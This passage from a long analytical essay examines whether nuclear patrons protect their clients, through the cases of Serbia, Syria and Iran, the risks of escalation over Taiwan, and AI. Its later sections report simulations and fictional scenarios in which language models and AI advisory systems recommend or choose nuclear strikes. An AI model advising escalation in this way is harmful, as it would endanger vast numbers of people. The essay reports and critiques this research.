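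Russia did not fight the United States over any of them. The paradox is one possible explanation, since Russia had weaker conventional forces, so it could not expect to win, and it could not escalate without risking its own destruction. But Russia had not promised to defend any of the three, and it may not have cared enough about them to fight.

### Serbia, 1999

Kosovo was a province of Serbia where most people were ethnic Albanians, and by 1998 Serbian forces were fighting Albanian separatists there. Serbia was the larger part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, whose president was Slobodan Milosevic. Early in 1999, Western governments pressed him to sign the Rambouillet Agreement. According to *The Conflict Over Kosovo* (Hosmer 2001), the agreement would have severely restricted Serbia's army and police in the province and brought in a NATO-led force. Serbs also expected it to lead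 to a referendum in which they would lose Kosovo, and it would have given NATO troops access to all of Yugoslavia. Milosevic refused to sign, and NATO began bombing on 24 March.

According to Hosmer, Milosevic expected the bombing to be limited and counted on Russia to press NATO to stop. Russia's first reactions were encouraging. Prime Minister Yevgeny Primakov was flying to Washington when he learned that strikes were imminent, and turned his plane around over the Atlantic. Russia suspended cooperation with NATO. In April, President Boris Yeltsin warned that pushing Russia into military action would mean a European war and possibly a world war. But Russia sent no forces to defend Belgrade. The International Crisis Group observed that from mid-April Milosevic played down hopes of a Russian rescue, and that Serbs came to see Russia as a mediator.

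By early June, Yeltsin had endorsed NATO's main conditions that all Serbian forces leave Kosovo and a NATO-led force enter. Hosmer attributes the change to Russia's economic and other interests in good relations with the West, and to Moscow's apparent belief that NATO was preparing to invade. Russia had defaulted on its debts the previous August and was seeking loans from the International Monetary Fund. Russia's envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, helped present the terms in Belgrade on 2 June, and Milosevic accepted them the next day.

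Russia's change of position made NATO's threat more frightening. Milosevic said that if Serbia had rejected terms that even Russia supported, NATO would have treated the refusal as a licence for "even more massive bombing". Hosmer considers fear of that bombing the main reason Milosevic gave in. As a defeated leader, Milosevic had a motive to say that his friends had left him no choice, but senior Yugoslav officials gave similar explanations at the time.

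Russia's one military move came after the bombing had stopped. On 11 June about 200 Russian peacekeepers stationed in Bosnia drove across Serbia and reached the airport at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, before NATO's troops did. Wesley Clark, NATO's American commander, wanted to block the runways so that Russia could not fly in more soldiers. Michael Jackson, the British general leading the force into Kosovo, refused, and later recalled telling Clark that he would not start a third world war for him. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria then refused to let Russian transport aircraft use their airspace. Russia eventually joined the peacekeeping force but did not get its own sector.

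Prospect's *Why Milosevic cracked* considers Russia's desertion too simple an explanation for Milosevic giving in, since it does not explain what Russia was trying to achieve. It looks for the answer in the Kremlin's conduct between 2 and 12 June, which it calls bizarre. One possibility is that Russia backed the withdrawal because it hoped to hold part of Kosovo, where Serbs could have kept some influence. If so, Russia was still interested in Serbia but lacked the means to get enough soldiers to Kosovo, which would favour conventional weakness as the explanation for its passivity.

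### Syria before and after the Russian deployment

Syria had been Moscow's partner since Soviet times. Their 1980 friendship treaty provided for consultation if either country faced a threat, but did not oblige Moscow to fight. In August 2013, two years into Syria's civil war, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed many hundreds of people in the Damascus suburbs. The United States blamed Bashar al-Assad's government. Barack Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a red line, and his commanders prepared to strike. Press reports described a list of up to about fifty targets, including air bases and command centres.

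Russia then had a small naval facility on the Syrian coast and some advisers, but no combat forces in the country. It protected Assad through diplomacy. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons after the British parliament had voted against joining the strikes and when Obama seemed likely to lose a vote in Congress. The United States agreed and cancelled the strikes. By June 2014 Syria had handed over the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons it had declared. International investigators blamed it for later sarin attacks, so it had evidently kept some back or made more.

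In September 2015 Russian aircraft began bombing Assad's opponents from an air base near Latakia. American aircraft were already attacking Islamic State elsewhere in Syria, so in October the two governments signed an agreement on flight safety and set up a telephone line between their commands. In November, Turkey shot down a Russian bomber, and Russia then brought in long-range S-400 air defence missiles.

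A year later, officials in Washington were discussing strikes on Assad's forces to stop their assault on Aleppo. The Russian defence ministry replied that any strike would endanger Russian servicemen, and that its air defence crews would probably have no time to check over the telephone line where incoming missiles were heading. This warning was close to Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance". The United States did not strike, though Obama had for years been reluctant to attack Assad.

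Donald Trump attacked Assad's forces twice. The first time, in April 2017, American ships fired 59 cruise missiles at the Shayrat air base after sarin killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun. Russian personnel were stationed in one part of the base, so American officers warned the Russians beforehand and planners kept the missiles away from that area. The warning probably also helped the Syrians, whose aircraft were flying from the base again within a day or so.

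In April 2018, after a chemical attack at Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites linked to chemical weapons. Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that planners had chosen the sites partly to reduce the risk to Russian forces. He said that the United States had used the telephone line to keep the airspace clear but had not told Russia the targets. The French defence minister, however, said that the allies had made sure the Russians were warned. A month earlier, Russia's chief of general staff had threatened to fire on both the missiles and their launchers if an attack endangered Russian troops. The strike killed no Russians, and Russia's own air defences did not fire.

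### What the Russian forces changed

The most informative comparison in these three cases is between Syria before and after Russian combat forces arrived in 2015, because the leader, the patron, the client and the immediate demand stayed the same. In 2013, American planners could consider striking air bases and command centres across the country. After 2015, they chose targets where Russians were absent or had time to take cover.

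The United States attacked Syria twice while Russian aircraft and missiles were there, but called off its attack in 2013, when Russia had almost nothing there that could have interfered. The Russian deployment seems to have influenced where and how heavily the United States struck more than whether it struck.

Even that conclusion is uncertain. The comparison is between a plan that was never carried out and two attacks that were, and the plan might have been scaled back before it was used. The president had also changed by the time of the attacks. By 2018 Assad had almost won the civil war, so a larger strike would have achieved less, and hitting three chemical weapons sites suited the limited aim of punishing chemical attacks. American planners may also have held back because Russia's decision to send forces showed them how much Syria mattered to Moscow, rather than to avoid hitting the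 particular Russians stationed there.

The United States never tried to conquer Syria or bomb Assad out of power, so the case cannot show whether the Russians would have stopped it. Trump later said that he had wanted to kill Assad in 2017 and that his defence secretary, James Mattis, had opposed it. In 2026 he ordered strikes that killed the leader of Iran, where Russia had no forces. The contrast fits the idea that stationing forces in a partner's country gives it some protection, but Mattis had left office long before the 2026 strikes, and the two wars had very different aims.

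Two other incidents in 2018 show how narrow the protection was. In February, pro-government fighters, including Russian mercenaries, attacked an American outpost near Deir ez-Zor. American officers asked the Russian command about the force over the telephone line, and the Russians said it was not theirs. American aircraft and artillery then killed perhaps a hundred of the attackers. Estimates of how many were Russian vary widely, and Moscow reacted mildly. In the earlier worked example, F is the loss a patron suffers by staying out after its people die. That loss is small if the patron can deny that they were its soldiers.

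In September, Syrian air defences aiming at Israeli aircraft shot down a Russian plane instead, killing all 15 people on board. Russia blamed Israel and gave Syria better air defence missiles, but did not retaliate. Israel had arrangements with Russia to avoid clashes, and had been bombing Iranian forces and their allies in Syria for years. The Russian deployment therefore did little to protect Assad's other partners, and even the deaths of acknowledged Russian servicemen did not automatically draw Russia into a war.

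### Iran, 2025–26

Russia and Iran signed a partnership treaty in Moscow in January 2025. If either country suffers aggression, the treaty requires the other not to help the aggressor and to work for a settlement under international law (Iran Watch, *Treaty on the Comprehensive Strategic Partnership*, 2025). It also commits them to consult and cooperate against common threats. *A new Russian-Iranian treaty* (2025), by the Warsaw research institute OSW, contrasts this with Russia's 2024 treaty with North Korea, which provides for mutual assistance against aggression. In April 2025, Russian deputy foreign minister Andrei Rudenko told parliament that the Iranian treaty did not mean a military alliance (The Moscow Times, *State Duma Ratifies Strategic Partnership Treaty With Iran*, 2025).

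The treaty was not yet in force when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 and the United States joined in by bombing Iranian nuclear sites. It took effect on 2 October, according to Iran Watch's *Comprehensive Strategic Partnership Treaty Between Iran Russia Enters into Force* (2025). Russia condemned the attacks and offered to mediate. Its most concrete concern was for the Russians building reactors at Bushehr, on Iran's southern coast. Vladimir Putin said Israel had agreed to guarantee their safety.

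On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran. They launched hundreds of strikes, some of which killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. Trump said he wanted regime change. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a route for much of the world's oil.

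Neither Russia nor China sent troops or entered the fighting. When strikes landed about 12 kilometres from Bushehr in early March, the Russian state nuclear company evacuated its non-essential staff. If Russia had wanted its citizens to serve as a tripwire, it would have had reason to leave them there, although few governments would use civilian engineers that way.

Russia and China also helped Iran in other ways. American officials said Russia gave Iran the positions of American ships and aircraft. Western intelligence agencies judged in June that Russian deliveries had helped Iran rebuild its missile stocks to about three-quarters of their pre-war level. UA.News' *US creates group to block supply routes to Iran via Caspian* cites a Reuters investigation which found that Iran imported at least $2 billion of military-related equipment, explosives and heavy trucks between January 2025 and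 June 2026. The goods came by ship from Russia, by road from Central Asia and by air from China. Chinese companies sold Iran satellite images and missile parts, and American press reports said Chinese imagery had guided an attack that killed three Americans in Jordan in June. The United States imposed sanctions on several Chinese companies but did not use force against China.

Some of the evidence for Russian help is weaker than the headlines suggest. The Insider's *Russia agreed to supply Iran with at least 90 missile launchers* describes a leaked Russian production plan with deliveries scheduled from late 2024 to December 2025, before the 2026 war. Nobody has confirmed that Russia shipped the launchers. 444.hu's *Financial Times* (2026), a Hungarian summary of that newspaper's reporting, quotes Hanna Notte, a specialist on Russian foreign policy. She thinks Russia still has red lines about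 taking part in the war, and describes its help as operationally useful but not a turning point.

The United States has found this help hard to cut off. Much of it crosses the Caspian Sea, which American warships cannot reach, and Russia and Iran endorse in their treaty the principle that only coastal states should have armed forces there. In November 2026 the American military set up a team of about 20 specialists in Florida to disrupt the traffic. Russia's ambassador in Tehran called the team a threat to the coastal states, according to Tehran Times' *Russian envoy warns US task force in Caspian Sea threatens littoral states*. Analysts cited by UA.News doubt that it can do much without help from countries in the region. Striking ships or ports would stop more of the cargo, but if they were Russian it would be an attack on Russia. A nuclear patron can therefore help a client from territory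 that the leader is reluctant to strike, as NATO countries have done for Ukraine.

### Two explanations for the patron's passivity

The table sets out the three cases.

| | Serbia, 1999 | Syria, 2013–18 | Iran, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patron's commitment | No defence treaty with Russia | Treaty of 1980 providing for consultation | Treaty of 2025 providing for consultation and no help to an aggressor; no defence treaty with China |
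| Patron's forces on the spot | None until about 200 Russians arrived after the bombing | No combat forces in 2013; Russian aircraft and air defences from 2015 | None; Russian civilians at Bushehr |
| Leader's conventional advantage | Overwhelming in the air; no ground invasion | Overwhelming, but with Russian air defences nearby after 2015 | Overwhelming in the air, but Iran could still hit bases and ships |
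| Demand | Serbian forces out of Kosovo, a NATO-led force in | Stop using chemical weapons and give them up; Obama also wanted Assad to step down | No nuclear weapon and, for much of the war, no enrichment; at first a new regime; later an open strait |
| Obtained | The main demands, without the referendum or access to all of Yugoslavia | The declared stockpile, but chemical attacks resumed and Assad stayed | Heavy damage, but no lasting agreement by late November 2026 |

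Suppose, as before, that fighting costs a patron 20 and that it loses nothing by staying out. If conventional weakness leaves it a 10% chance of saving the client, it should fight only if the client is worth more than 200. With a 50% chance, that threshold falls to 40. A patron may therefore stay out because it is weak, because it cares little, or both. These calculations include no nuclear risk, so Russia's passivity, like America's over Crimea, is consistent with the paradox but can be explained without it.

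Conventional weakness clearly mattered. In 1999 Russia could not reinforce 200 soldiers at an airport, and in 2026 much of its army was fighting in Ukraine. China stayed out too, although it was not at war, was far richer than Russia, and bought more than 80% of the oil Iran exported. This suggests that the war in Ukraine was not the only obstacle. But weakness may still explain why China stayed out, because it would have found it very hard to fight the United States in the Persian Gulf.

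Weakness does less to explain why serious nuclear threats have been absent. In Powell's model, a weak but resolute state can make up for a smaller army by making a war more dangerous. Yeltsin hinted at this in his 1999 warning but soon turned to negotiation, and Russia does not appear to have tried it for Iran in 2026. Russia may have had too little at stake in both cases. If a patron values its client at 50 and would lose 10,000 in a nuclear war, creating a 1% chance of that war to save the client carries an expected loss of 100. The threat is not worth making even if it is certain to work.

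Russia's conventional forces were also weaker than NATO's during the war in Ukraine, but Russia made nuclear threats there, where its own army was fighting for territory it claimed. Its failure to go further for Serbia or Iran is therefore better explained by low stakes than by conventional weakness, though weakness explains why its less risky measures achieved so little.

Russia also stood to gain from the war in Iran. Disrupted Gulf oil exports raised prices, and Reuters calculated Russia's revenue from its main oil tax at about 700 billion roubles in April 2026, up from 327 billion in March. Putin was also negotiating with Trump over Ukraine. A patron in this position may want its client to survive without wanting the war to end quickly. The worked example leaves out the benefits a patron can gain from a war.

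The effect of lacking a defence treaty is harder to assess because none of the three clients had one. The comparison with NATO's Baltic members suggests that a treaty can make staying out more damaging for an ally, but these cases cannot show whether Russia would have honoured a promise to Serbia or Iran. The selection problem in the statistical studies applies here too, since the United States may prefer targets that nobody has promised to defend.

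Fear of a clash between nuclear powers is clearest in the behaviour of the stronger power. Jackson refused to confront the Russians at Pristina, and American planners designed their missile strikes in Syria to avoid Russian troops. Once its rival's forces are in place, the stronger power has to decide whether to risk killing them. But a sensible commander would avoid fighting Russia over an airport or a runway even if neither side had nuclear weapons.

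### Military superiority and political results

Superior force produced its clearest political success in Serbia, but only after eleven weeks of bombing. During that time Serbian forces drove some 700,000 people into Macedonia and Albania, the kind of disaster that NATO had gone to war to prevent. Hosmer found that the bombing did not greatly weaken the Serbian army. Most of the pressure on Milosevic came from damage to bridges, power supplies and factories, which made the public weary of the war and frightened the ruling elite. He could then give up Kosovo without immediately losing power.

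The United States killed Iran's head of state, Khamenei, but did not get the agreement it wanted. His son succeeded him. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that a June memorandum would have required Iran to reopen the strait and at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for a suspension of sanctions. Fighting resumed in early July. By October it was unclear whether the United States still insisted on zero enrichment in a final deal, according to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026).

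In November American negotiators were again demanding written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and not resume enrichment, while Iran refused to send the uranium abroad. Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* also quotes Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asking what the point of an agreement is "if it is violated two months later and war resumes". A threat of more bombing can persuade a government to give way only if it believes that doing so will stop the bombing. Israel and the United States had attacked Iran in February during negotiations, which made any promise to stop harder to believe.

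Unlike Serbia, Iran could also put pressure on the United States by closing the Strait of Hormuz. The strait was open before the war, so by the autumn the United States was bargaining partly to undo a consequence of its own attack. Higher fuel prices contributed to the Republican Party's loss of both houses of Congress in November. Pakistan Times' *Trump says Iran wants to end war* reports that smaller-scale fighting continued and that Trump indicated a decision on new strikes could wait until 2027.

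Russia's conduct may have contributed to the different results, since it endorsed NATO's terms in 1999 but helped Iran rearm in 2026. It is impossible to say how much, because the demands differed greatly. NATO asked Milosevic for a province, whereas Trump began by telling Iran's rulers that he wanted them gone, which gave them little reason to think concessions would save them.

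## Whether a limited war would stay limited

Russia kept its own forces out of the fighting over Serbia and Iran, so neither war came close to a nuclear exchange. If a patron does fight, both sides have to worry about the chance, r, that limited fighting becomes nuclear. In the earlier worked example, an attack that was worthwhile when r was 0.05% was a clear mistake when r was 0.5%.

Those numbers were invented, and there is little historical evidence for better ones because nuclear powers have fought each other directly only a handful of times. If each clash had a 10% chance of turning nuclear, there would still be about a 35% chance of ten in a row passing without nuclear use. Most work on r is therefore about how a war could escalate and what would make each route more or less likely.

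### How limited fighting could turn nuclear

An attacker may damage its enemy's nuclear forces without meaning to. Conventional and nuclear weapons can share air bases, radars, satellites and command posts, so a strike intended to win the conventional war may also weaken the enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. India's strikes on Pakistani air bases in May 2025 carried this danger. A state hit in this way would know that it had lost part of its arsenal or warning system, but not whether the attacker intended that. Its leaders may conclude that the attacker is trying to disarm them and that they should use their nuclear weapons while they still can.

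Cyberattacks and electronic jamming can be as dangerous as bombs in escalating a limited war. They kill few people directly, so the attacker may consider them mild. But if they disable a radar that warns of nuclear missiles, the victim may mistake them for the start of a nuclear attack.

A state that is losing a conventional war may also use a nuclear weapon to stop the enemy's advance, or to frighten the enemy into stopping. The American intelligence estimate of September 2022 described this danger in the event of a Russian collapse in Ukraine.

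This danger also complicates Schram's finding that a lopsided war is safer because it ends sooner. In the earlier illustration of his model, an even war had about a 0.2% chance of a nuclear exchange and a lopsided one about 0.07%. If desperation raised the lopsided war's nuclear rate n from 0.008 to 0.03, its chance of a nuclear exchange would rise to about 0.27%, making it more dangerous than the even war.

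Governments also have to guess where the nuclear threshold lies. Pakistan's warning about losing "a large part" of its territory left Indian planners to guess how much territory that meant. Such vagueness is often deliberate, because an attacker who knows the exact threshold can safely go right up to it. But it also increases the risk that an attacker will cross the threshold by mistake. Johnson cites a Taiwan war game run by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, in which escalation could quickly get out of control because the two sides did not know each other's red lines. The game also suggested that China might carry out a limited nuclear demonstration despite its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

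All of these dangers are worse when leaders have little time. If they have only ten minutes to respond to a false report of an incoming attack, they may act before anyone finds an error that officers would find with a day to check.

### Central Europe and the Taiwan Strait

Where two nuclear powers fight affects how easily they can keep the war limited. In *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox*, Hiim and Tunsjø (2025) compare Cold War Europe with the seas of East Asia. They conclude that a limited conventional war is more likely in East Asia today than a land war was in Europe then, and that a war in East Asia may escalate to a limited nuclear war.

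Western leaders grew more afraid of a Soviet attack in the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union acquired a second-strike capability. Hiim and Tunsjø explain in *The Geography of a U.S.-China War* that geography discouraged such an attack. Central Europe was small and full of cities and military targets. A war there would probably have moved fast and killed many people, and commanders would have struggled to tell tactical targets from strategic ones. Neither side expected to keep it limited. The United States also had so much to lose in Europe that its promise to fight was fairly credible.

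Water separates China from Taiwan and from most of America's allies in the region. Chinese leaders regard Taiwan as a renegade province, while losing Taiwan would hurt the United States but not threaten American survival. The United States has no tripwire force on the island and has given it no firm guarantee. Chinese leaders could therefore persuade themselves, rightly or wrongly, that the United States would stay out. If it did fight, the two sides might tacitly agree to confine the war to the island and the sea and air around it. By this reasoning, a war over Taiwan is more likely because it looks easier to contain.

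Hiim and Tunsjø apply similar reasoning to nuclear weapons. Research from the early 1980s found that NATO would have needed hundreds of battlefield nuclear weapons to stop a significant share of the Soviet Union's 20,000 tanks. Using them would have killed perhaps a million people or more, and further escalation would have been very likely. East Asia has fewer valuable military targets, and some are far from any city. One or a few accurate nuclear weapons could sink an aircraft carrier or wreck a port, which might change the course of the war.

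According to the American defence department, Chinese leaders have feared since 2018 that the United States would use low-yield nuclear weapons against a Chinese invasion fleet. American analysts also fear that China would threaten or carry out limited nuclear strikes if it were about to lose.

A war could be both more tempting and more likely to involve nuclear weapons because r covers two very different outcomes, limited nuclear use and all-out nuclear war. Suppose that an attacker would lose 500 from the first and 10,000 from the second. The chances in the table are invented.

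| | Chance of limited nuclear use only | Chance of all-out nuclear war | Attacker's expected nuclear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land war in a crowded theatre | 1% | 20% | 2,005 |
| War around an island | 5% | 0.5% | 75 |

An attacker who expected to gain 100 before counting these losses would attack the island but not in the crowded theatre, even though the island war is five times as likely to involve limited nuclear use.

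The argument depends on both sides keeping the fighting inside the boundary around Taiwan, but each would have military reasons to cross it. Many of the aircraft and missiles that would decide the battle would operate from outside it. Hiim and Tunsjø accept that the United States would have to decide whether to attack targets on the Chinese mainland, and China whether to attack American bases in Japan and Guam. A side losing inside the boundary would be especially tempted to widen the war.

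In a war game described by the Heritage Foundation (2026), an American research institute, the fighting spread early. The Chinese side struck American bases and ships, launched cyberattacks on ports, asked Russia for more bomber patrols near Alaska and got North Korea to mobilise its conventional forces. The American side limited its strikes to targets connected with the invasion, but it also moved aircraft with nuclear bombs to South Korea and Japan. By the second turn, the Chinese side feared a nuclear strike on the ground its troops had seized. A single game cannot show how likely these events are, but this one shows that a side can keep its conventional attacks narrow and still alarm its opponent with a nuclear signal.

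A failed invasion of Taiwan might threaten the Chinese leadership's hold on power, whereas America would survive a defeat there. Leaders at risk of losing power have more reason to gamble on a nuclear strike, even if the fighting has been confined to a small area. If Chinese leaders recognise this danger in advance, they should be less willing to invade.

China's leaders may also have little reason to invade Taiwan even if they are confident that the war would stay limited. Hiim and Tunsjø call crossing the Taiwan Strait a daunting task. China would have to land its troops near a few beaches, where they would be vulnerable, and then control an island of 23 million people, possibly while fighting guerrillas. It is also doubtful that taking Taiwan would make China richer or safer.

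Hiim and Tunsjø recommend relying on conventional defence, since Chinese leaders may not believe that the United States would risk a nuclear attack on New York to defend Taipei. Their strategy is deterrence by denial, in which the United States would supply anti-ship missiles, train Taiwan's forces and work with Japan and other allies. But if China attacked anyway and the defence succeeded, China would be losing and so more tempted to use nuclear weapons.

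### Johnson's two stories about AI and Taiwan

Johnson sets his argument about AI in the same strait. He expects AI-enabled weapons to leave leaders less time to think and to make fast, complicated operations more confusing. He also expects them to cause new misunderstandings and accidents where people and machines fight together. He illustrates this with two fictional scenarios set in 2030.

In the scenario he calls a "flash war", China and the United States have rushed AI advisory systems into service without fully testing them. The American system was meant for tasks such as logistics and cyber operations. At 6.30 one morning, a Taiwanese coastguard boat collides with a Chinese drone vessel and sinks it. Bots and fabricated videos inflame the dispute within minutes. Cyberattacks hit American and Taiwanese military networks, and American sensors detect suspicious movements of Chinese nuclear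 missile launchers.

The American system recommends a show of force, so the White House sends an uncrewed strategic bomber over the strait. The Chinese system classifies the increase in American military communications as a sign of a coming attack and recommends a preemptive conventional strike on targets such as Guam. China's military leaders approve. At 7.55 the American system warns of the attack and recommends a limited nuclear response. The exchange that follows kills millions, and the systems' designers cannot fully explain the recommendations afterwards.

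In this story, only 85 minutes pass between the collision and the advice to use nuclear weapons, even though neither side uses fully autonomous weapons and people approve the decisive attacks. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear use. The story could unfold this way even if both governments kept that promise.

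The other scenario begins with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Chinese drones that are out of contact with their controllers attack and disable an American aircraft carrier. The United States responds with a conventional air strike on Yulin, a Chinese naval base on Hainan that houses nuclear-armed submarines. Beijing interprets the strike as an attempt to destroy part of its nuclear deterrent. It attacks American bases in Japan and Guam and detonates a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii, so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics without damaging the islands. Each government thinks its own actions are measured but cannot convince the other that they are.

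These stories illustrate a mechanism, but they cannot show how often real crises would follow the same path, because a writer can make any chain of events end in nuclear war. Johnson says he means to illustrate, not predict, and admits that fictional accounts of future wars cannot be proved false. He nevertheless concludes that the stories support the brinkmanship model over the red-line model. They fit Jervis's objection that governments cannot fully control a small war, but they are weak support for the brinkmanship model's claim that a government can gain from the danger, since nobody in them gains anything.

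The stories also do little to isolate the effect of AI, because Johnson includes no versions without it. A president could order ordinary aircraft to bomb Yulin, and the attack would alarm Beijing just as much. The carrier attack depends more on autonomy, although a submarine crew out of contact might make the same mistake. In the flash war, Johnson assumes from the start that both countries have put AI into their nuclear command networks. He mentions in a footnote that human commanders might have gained more time and averted the war.

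The fabricated videos in the flash war have a real counterpart in the fake audio of a Pakistani nuclear alert that circulated in May 2025.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in simulated crises. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, and the other had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

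Each turn, every model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced its intended action. It then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement, without seeing the opponent's choice. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. When a model chose a nuclear signal or anything more severe, there was a 5–15% chance that an accident would push the action one to three steps higher. The opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

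Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The 95% probably overstates actual use somewhat, because the count appears to include everything from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and the scale places a threat to destroy cities above such a strike. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule produced it twice after GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower step. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

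GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, and typically escalated no further than moving nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight and typically went as far as threatening cities. Two dangers described earlier seem to have combined here, since the model was short of time and often facing defeat.

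But the rules gave anyone playing to win a reason to escalate. The side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' choices, and a side with enough territory won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the scoring included nothing like N, the enormous loss from nuclear war, unless both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. A model that chose a concession would usually have lost territory. In one scenario, each player was told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction.

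Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding. He also notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other scenario details. The frequency of accidents also came from the game's rules, so it isn't evidence about real armies. If two players each make ten nuclear-level moves, with a 5% risk of an accident on each move, the chance of at least one accident is about 64%.

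Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, tested eight models without an opponent or a score. They gave each model 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and asked it to recommend one of a few listed actions. They varied the wording and the country that the model advised, and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers in total.

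| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 8 |
| Task | 21 games of up to 40 turns | Single questions with fixed options |
| Opponent | Another model or a copy | None |
| Reward for escalating | Territory and victory | None |
| Nuclear use | Reported in 95% of games | Under 2% of escalation answers |
| Nuclear threats | At least a nuclear signal in every game | 8–22% of escalation answers, depending on the model |

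The models' behaviour differed less than the two figures for nuclear use suggest, because one figure counts games and the other counts individual answers. The average game had about 16 turns, or 31 choices between the two players. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one. The rules, the opponents and the choice of models probably explain much of the remaining gap. GPT-5.2, which took part in both experiments, rarely recommended nuclear use when answering single questions but escalated past the level of limited nuclear use in every game with a deadline.

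A model's answers may also change when the prompt stays the same. In the experiment by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap could reflect real differences in doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it a bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear recommendations for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

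Earlier experiments also found escalation. Rivera and colleagues had models run eight simulated countries for 14 simulated days. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model escalated suddenly, sometimes to nuclear use, with no predictable pattern. Comparing models with people would be more useful for judging r, but neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players face the same choices. Lamparth and colleagues made such a comparison in a war game between the United States and China and found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts, but the game had no nuclear options.

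None of these experiments can supply a value for r, because a president has advisers, could lose a family and a country, and can telephone the other side, ask for more information or wait. The experiments are more relevant to the advice a president receives. An officer who asks a model for options might get a suggestion to make a nuclear threat on one attempt and to send a diplomatic note on the next, and might not know that the answer depended on chance. The military may also give a model its own instructions and documents, and Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system could behave differently from the versions they tested.

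### How AI could make escalation less likely

AI could also remove some causes of escalation. Johnson accepts that it can improve early warning, threat detection and decision support in nuclear command systems, and that this would make a successful first strike harder. In his flash war scenario, a system that correctly explained the movements of the Chinese launchers might have stopped the crisis. Software could also help expose a fabricated recording, or compare satellite images to verify that an opponent had returned its missiles to base.

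Whether such improvements lower r depends partly on how governments use the time they gain. Suppose, again with invented values, that a war has a 2% chance of producing a serious false alarm and that, if one occurs, there is a 5% chance that leaders launch nuclear weapons before anyone finds the mistake. The nuclear risk from false alarms is then 0.1%.

| Effect of AI | Chance of a serious false alarm | Chance that leaders act on it | Nuclear risk |
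|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Better warning | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Better warning and more time to check | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Better warning but a faster war | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |

In the last row, AI halves the number of false alarms, but the danger still doubles because the war leaves less time to recognize an alarm as false. Better sensors may also prevent fewer errors than expected. Johnson points out that Israel's excellent electronic intelligence did not prevent it from misjudging Hamas's capabilities and intentions before the attack of October 2023.

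A commander who knows where the enemy keeps its nuclear missiles can avoid hitting them by accident, but can also destroy them on purpose. The enemy cannot easily tell which the commander intends. A state that is behind in AI may therefore feel less secure as its rival's targeting improves, even if the rival only wants to keep the war limited.

A real fall in r could also encourage governments to start more wars. If better warning cut the risk per war from 0.1% to 0.05% but limited wars became three times as common, the total risk would rise by half. Johnson makes a related point about AI in nuclear command systems, drawing on Jervis's remark about better brakes in the game of Chicken.

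Fear of AI might discourage limited attacks. A leader who distrusts automated systems, either the enemy's or their own, may decide that even a small attack could escalate beyond control. This would weaken the paradox, which depends on leaders believing that limited attacks are reasonably safe. The fear could deter a leader even if the systems were more reliable than the leader thought.

However, a government could exploit that fear. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible because it reduces human control. A state with a weaker army might therefore automate part of its nuclear response to discourage limited attacks, much as Powell's weak but resolute state moves nuclear weapons towards the front. This might lead to fewer attacks, but each would carry a higher risk of a nuclear launch that no leader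 had chosen.

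## What an AI lead would change for a lagging patron's allies

Suppose one nuclear power gets far ahead of a nuclear-armed rival in AI. The paradox applies to the rival's allies only if the rival keeps a secure second-strike capability. Without that capability there is no stalemate, and the leader can threaten the rival itself.

### Would the patron keep its second strike?

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think it probably would. In a 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, they described three ways an attacker could take away a rival's second strike. It could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build missile defences strong enough to stop whatever survived.

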